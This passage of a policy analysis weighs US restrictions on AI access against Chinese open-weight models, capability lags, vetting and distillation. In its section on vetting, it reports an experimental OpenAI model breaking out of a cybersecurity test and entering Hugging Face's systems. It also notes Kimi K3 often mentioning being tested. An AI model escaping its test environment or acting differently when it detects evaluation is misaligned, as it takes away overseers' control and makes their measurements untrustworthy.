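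India shows why price may matter more than access restrictions. OpenAI serves India, and the Indian and Chinese governments are not close. Yet Kotasthane and colleagues cite a report that Indian companies are switching to Chinese models to save money, and one investor said start-ups had cut their costs by about 90%. A company that moved to Qwen because it was cheap will probably leave when a cheaper model appears. Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that customers aren't locked in yet, even though people have published over 200,000 models derived from Qwen.

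These views are compatible if price explains why people start using Chinese models and how hard it is to switch determines whether they stay. Switching is easy for a scientist who sends questions through OpenRouter, who only has to change the model's name in a program. It is harder for a laboratory that has spent months fine-tuning Qwen on its own data, because it would have to repeat the training on another model.

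Beijing can't cut off either kind of user the way Washington cut off access to Fable 5. China can delay or withhold the next version of Qwen, but it can't take back a downloaded copy. This makes Chinese open weights attractive to people who worry about losing access, but it also gives China little leverage over them. A university that uses Huawei's cloud is more exposed, since Huawei could suspend its account.

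### How much of the gain comes from American restrictions

The blocked countries other than China have only about 2% of the world's AI users, too few to explain much of what China and its AI companies gain by not restricting access. Most people there who choose DeepSeek use its free chatbot, and sanctions make it difficult for many of the others to pay a foreign company. The block may therefore bring DeepSeek little money, even if it matters a great deal to a scientist in Minsk.

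Chinese open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025, according to a study that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. The country lists were already in place, so the timing suggests that the rise came from better models rather than from the lists, as with the scientific papers and the downloads.

China itself is a far larger market. Public bodies and companies there have bought Chinese AI services while American providers refused to serve them. But lifting the American restrictions would expose Chinese developers to more competition only if China also lifted its own block, and even then its government would probably favour domestic suppliers.

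Topic refusals may bring Chinese developers a small gain in countries with full access. The Chinese models' reports in the Birmingham test cost less than $1 each, so even if thousands of biologists kept such a model as a backup, they would add little to a developer's income. The developer might gain more if those biologists recommended the model to others.

Of these gains, the diplomatic one probably depends most on American restrictions. Xi's appeal to countries that feel left out is more persuasive because some of them can't use ChatGPT, though Beijing could still point to the controls on chips if OpenAI served every country. Without the restrictions, Singapore would still have had reasons to choose Qwen, and Indian start-ups would still want to save money.

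## Whether a restriction still works when an open substitute exists

Even if the American restrictions earn Chinese developers very little, they are worth keeping only if they protect someone. Their main safety purpose is to make dangerous projects less likely to succeed. Once a good open-weight model exists, the benefit depends on how much the closed model would have added:

benefit = number of dangerous users stopped × (risk with the closed model − risk with what they use instead)

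The cost is the legitimate work that scientists give up, plus any dangerous work that moves to where no provider can see it.

Suppose a weapons scientist has a 2% chance of success with Kimi. These made-up figures show what happens when a block moves that person from a closed model to Kimi:

| Closed model | Chance of success with it | Chance with Kimi | Effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filters | 3% | 2% | 1 point lower |
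| Without filters, after Kimi improves | 3% | 2.9% | 0.1 points lower |
| With filters that work | 1% | 2% | 1 point higher |

The last row applies to country blocks on models that already have good biology filters. If Claude's filters work, barring a Russian weapons scientist from Claude adds no protection and could make things worse. In practice, someone that determined has probably tried Kimi already, so the block would change little except that Anthropic would see less of what they do. If the filters often fail, as they did in three of the five cases Anthropic published, a country block can make up for some of the failures.

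Topic refusals belong in the first two rows, because without them the scientist would have the unfiltered model. Their benefit shrinks as Kimi improves, but it becomes negative only if the refusals also drive away people the provider could usefully have monitored.

### How far behind the open models are

Nobody can measure these risks directly, so researchers measure capability instead and express the gap as time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. The lag is the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that matched the open model's score, in this case Claude Fable 5.1. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model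 comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for general capability in the first part of 2026. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on Epoch's combined score for hacking tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched older American models: GPT-5.2 from December overall and Claude Opus 4.6 from February in hacking.

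| Field | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months | Raschka |
| General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |
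| Biology | – | No published figure | – |

A model's overall lag doesn't reliably predict its lag in a particular skill. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in hacking than overall, but Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking. K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights were released, yet it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. The leading American models averaged 76.2% with their filters off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks and K3 in none.

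Public benchmarks also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90%. On a private set that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 80%.

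There seems to be no estimate in months for biology. The nearest is from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, which puts GLM-5.2 "a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's private biology test can't be used to estimate the gap because it doesn't check whether the answers are right. On a broader test of science olympiad questions, including biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the three leading American models scored between 79% and 83%, but these questions have little to do with the skills needed to grow a virus.

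UK AISI could probably produce a figure for biology quite easily by repeating its hacking comparison with its own biology tests. But new biology tests may be hard to interpret too, because a model that recognises a test may do better or refuse more often than it would for an ordinary user. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that, while working, Kimi K3 mentions being tested far more often than Claude or the GPT models do.

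### When a few months matter

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best example of a useful delay. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues describe this as a head start before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, about five months later. Anthropic has an interest in describing it this way, and finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. Still, attackers can't use GLM-5.3 to exploit the flaws that were fixed in those months.

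Biologists would find it harder to make good use of five months. Even the fastest Covid vaccines took most of a year to reach the public. Governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders within five months, but only if they knew which new ability to prepare for. A restriction on biology questions therefore provides less protection per month than one on hacking, unless the lag in biology turns out to be much longer.

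If open models always stay six months behind closed ones, defenders get a six-month head start on each new dangerous ability. But once an open model can do something dangerous, restricting better closed models does very little to prevent that particular danger.

An open model that scores lower than a closed one on a benchmark isn't necessarily less dangerous. Epoch AI found in an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might do this more cheaply or succeed against harder targets, but the open one is good enough for a criminal who wants to attack Firefox users.

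If a task needs slightly more skill than any open model has, even a gap of a few benchmark points could decide whether it succeeds. But The Next Web quotes SaferAI's Henry Papadatos as saying that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A weaker model that refuses nothing may be more dangerous than a stronger one with a good filter. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark.

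### Denying the best models to weapons states

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, wants only trusted researchers to have models this capable. According to Volz, Weber would deny them to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because those states continue to develop banned biological weapons.

There is a good argument for restricting access based on a scientist's employer. A lone amateur with a chatbot still lacks a laboratory, materials and practical skill, but a state programme has all of these, so a slightly better model could help it more. Anthropic says its models from the previous year couldn't meaningfully help with dangerous biology and its current ones can do more, so past experience with weaker models isn't very reassuring. A scientist's purpose is also hard to judge from the questions. One scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for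 experiments to make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Such work can lead to vaccines, and Anthropic couldn't tell what these experiments were for, but it could see that a military institute would carry them out. When the questions are ambiguous, the employer may be the best evidence of a scientist's purpose.

State programmes are probably the hardest users to stop. A university may not have enough chips to run Kimi K3, but a government laboratory in Russia or China very likely does, and it can also pay resellers for Claude. A country block mostly stops people with fewer resources, and most of the research that Anthropic reviewed from what it calls adversarial state institutions was ordinary civilian science. Weber is right about who would gain most from a better model, but a country block would stop few of those users while stopping many others.

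US sanctions generally stop American companies from serving people in North Korea, Cuba and Iran without permission or an exemption. No comparable ban covers every university in Russia or China, though many organisations there are off limits, including some research institutes. OpenAI could therefore admit some researchers in Nanjing by changing its own policy, but it would probably need the government's agreement to admit researchers in Tehran. A biologist in Tehran can't earn an exception by doing harmless work, such as research on malaria.

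### Delays that nobody uses

The security expert Bruce Schneier reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Weber after the US government put Fable 5 under export controls in June. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), an essay on his blog Schneier on Security, he estimates that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open ones less than a year, so a ban on one model can at best delay the problem briefly. He thinks the delay could be valuable if governments used it to agree on what to do, but he sees no institution that could make them do so.

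Schneier adds that much of a model's power comes from its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools and breaks a task into steps. Anyone can improve a harness without a data centre. He cites a company in Prague that used a much smaller, cheaper model and a better harness to reproduce the few Anthropic hacking results that outsiders could check. If such results are common, benchmarks that test models without good harnesses overstate how much capability a restriction withholds.

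Events since then mostly support his forecast. GLM-5.3 came out well within the year he gave. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reports that GLM-5.2 averaged only 11 steps in a simulated network attack, while Kimi K3, unveiled a month later, averaged 17 in the same test. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a joint warning from the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies as an admission that they can no longer keep AI hacking tools away from malicious people.

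But nearly all this evidence is about hacking, where a harness can run an attack and immediately check whether it worked. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, so better software may close the gap more slowly in biology, though nobody has measured this. Schneier is also too pessimistic about using the time a restriction provides, since the organisations with Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws without any agreement between governments.

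His argument is the fairest to excluded scientists because it gives little reason to keep them out. But it doesn't help them much in practice, since a company that fully accepted it would still have to obey US sanctions.

### Checking people instead of countries

Vetted access, which the companies already offer to some institutions, could avoid some of the drawbacks of both country blocks and topic refusals. A broader version would consider each scientist's publications, funding and laboratory, wherever the scientist lives.

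Dangerous applicants are rare, so most of the people rejected by even a good check are harmless. Suppose 10,000 biologists apply and five are dangerous. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the others will stop four or five dangerous people and refuse about 500 harmless ones. That is far better than refusing all 10,000, but the 500 will still want a model, and they can use Kimi. The wrong refusals would probably fall most heavily on young scientists, small institutes and people whose papers aren't in English, because they have less evidence to show that they are legitimate.

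Vetting also takes time that people may not have. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack. As a well-known American company, Hugging Face would surely have passed any sensible check, but it would have needed to pass before the attack began.

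Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that providers offer special access for research on defence, but that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it. Virologists who study how viruses escape immunity could have the same problem, because their work may look like an attempt to make a virus worse.

In blocked countries, the main obstacle is deciding who can be trusted to vouch for researchers. OpenAI relies partly on researchers' institutions for this, and Weber would presumably not accept the word of a Russian state institute. A foreign funder or a long-standing co-author might be more credible. Under a mixed system, companies could check individuals in China and Russia, exclude military institutes, and ask the US government for exemptions for particular projects in Iran or Cuba. This would cost more than using a country list, and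 the companies have little commercial reason to pay for it because it would bring them few customers.

### Better-protected open models from America and its allies

If excluded scientists are going to download a model anyway, the United States and its allies could offer them a better one. An American laboratory that posts weights publicly doesn't have to sell to anyone in Iran, and no one has to vet the people who download them. US rules have also generally been more lenient about published software than about services to a particular customer. Schneier wants public money for open models whose origins and biases people can examine, along with harnesses that balance capability and safety.

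The first problem is quality. In December, Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by three months, so a chemist in Minsk who chose Ergo, the American model, would give up some capability. She might never notice the difference when translating papers or writing code, and an American model that runs on cheaper hardware could easily be more useful to her than a giant Chinese one.

The second problem is that the protection might not last. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that developers can meaningfully reduce the risks of open weights. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more promising methods, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says it slows or deters attackers without fully stopping them. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of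 its training data. Another team then trained the model further on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses and recovered part of the missing ability. This kind of retraining used to require experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants are making it easier.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding release in stages, with a model becoming more open only as its developer shows it is safe. That could work well for people whose only problem is their location. It helps the virologist in Boston much less, because a careful developer leaves out the parts she needs. If the American open model is weak on viruses and Kimi isn't, she will still choose Kimi.

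Open American models would therefore help most where sanctions make hosted access impossible, while vetting would help most with sensitive biology in countries the companies serve. The two remedies would help mostly different people, so there is little need to choose between them.

### If China stops releasing its best models

All these arguments depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish the weights of strong models. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, told AFP in an article published by eNCA that he expects China to lose its enthusiasm for open models as capable as Mythos if such models prove risky. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar prediction about hacking and biology from Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego. A government that worries about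 stability has no obvious reason to want criminals in its own country to have powerful hacking tools.

Open-weight developers are showing early signs of caution. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it published the weights after two weeks of testing with them. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Z.ai's partners had a much shorter head start than the five months Mythos Preview's users had, but the reasoning is similar.

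Neither the Chinese nor the US government has gone much further. China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web. The White House's voluntary review of leading models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. China's proposed export controls could be used to hold back weights, but so far companies have continued to get approval.

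If China stopped releasing open models, American restrictions would become more effective but also more harmful to legitimate science. People could keep the models they had already downloaded, but Raschka's 93-day lag would grow to about 15 months after a year. Both Weber's weapons scientist and the malaria researcher in Tehran would fall behind. At present, open weights undo part of the protection that restrictions provide and part of the unfairness they cause.

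### If American companies stop distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The technique is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it. If Chinese models depend on it, stopping it would widen their lag behind American models and make every other restriction more valuable.

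The public evidence on distillation is mixed. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might have been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that this is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond. Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

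Moonshot says that Kimi K3's improvement came from its own design work. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) supports this with the timing of the next release. After Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, Chinese companies released no major flagship for over two months, and many people took this as proof that they had relied on copying. Then Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro, which was much better than K3. Raschka's figures support part of the argument, since the lag at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers before the defences improved and trained on them afterwards, so one release can't show whether it relied on distillation.

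Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. If American models refuse to write attacks, there are few such answers to copy. If so, topic refusals keep dangerous skills out of copied models as well as away from users, a benefit that the comparison at the start of this section leaves out. The benefit doesn't last forever. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 at finding software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which requires no answers from Claude. Such practice is much harder to set up for laboratory biology, so the benefit may last longer there.

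A company that copies Claude and a scientist in Nanjing who uses it for research may go through the same resellers, and both may send thousands of automated requests. Stricter checks on resellers to stop distillation would probably cut off the scientist as well as the company, and the scientist would then have good reason to download the company's model.
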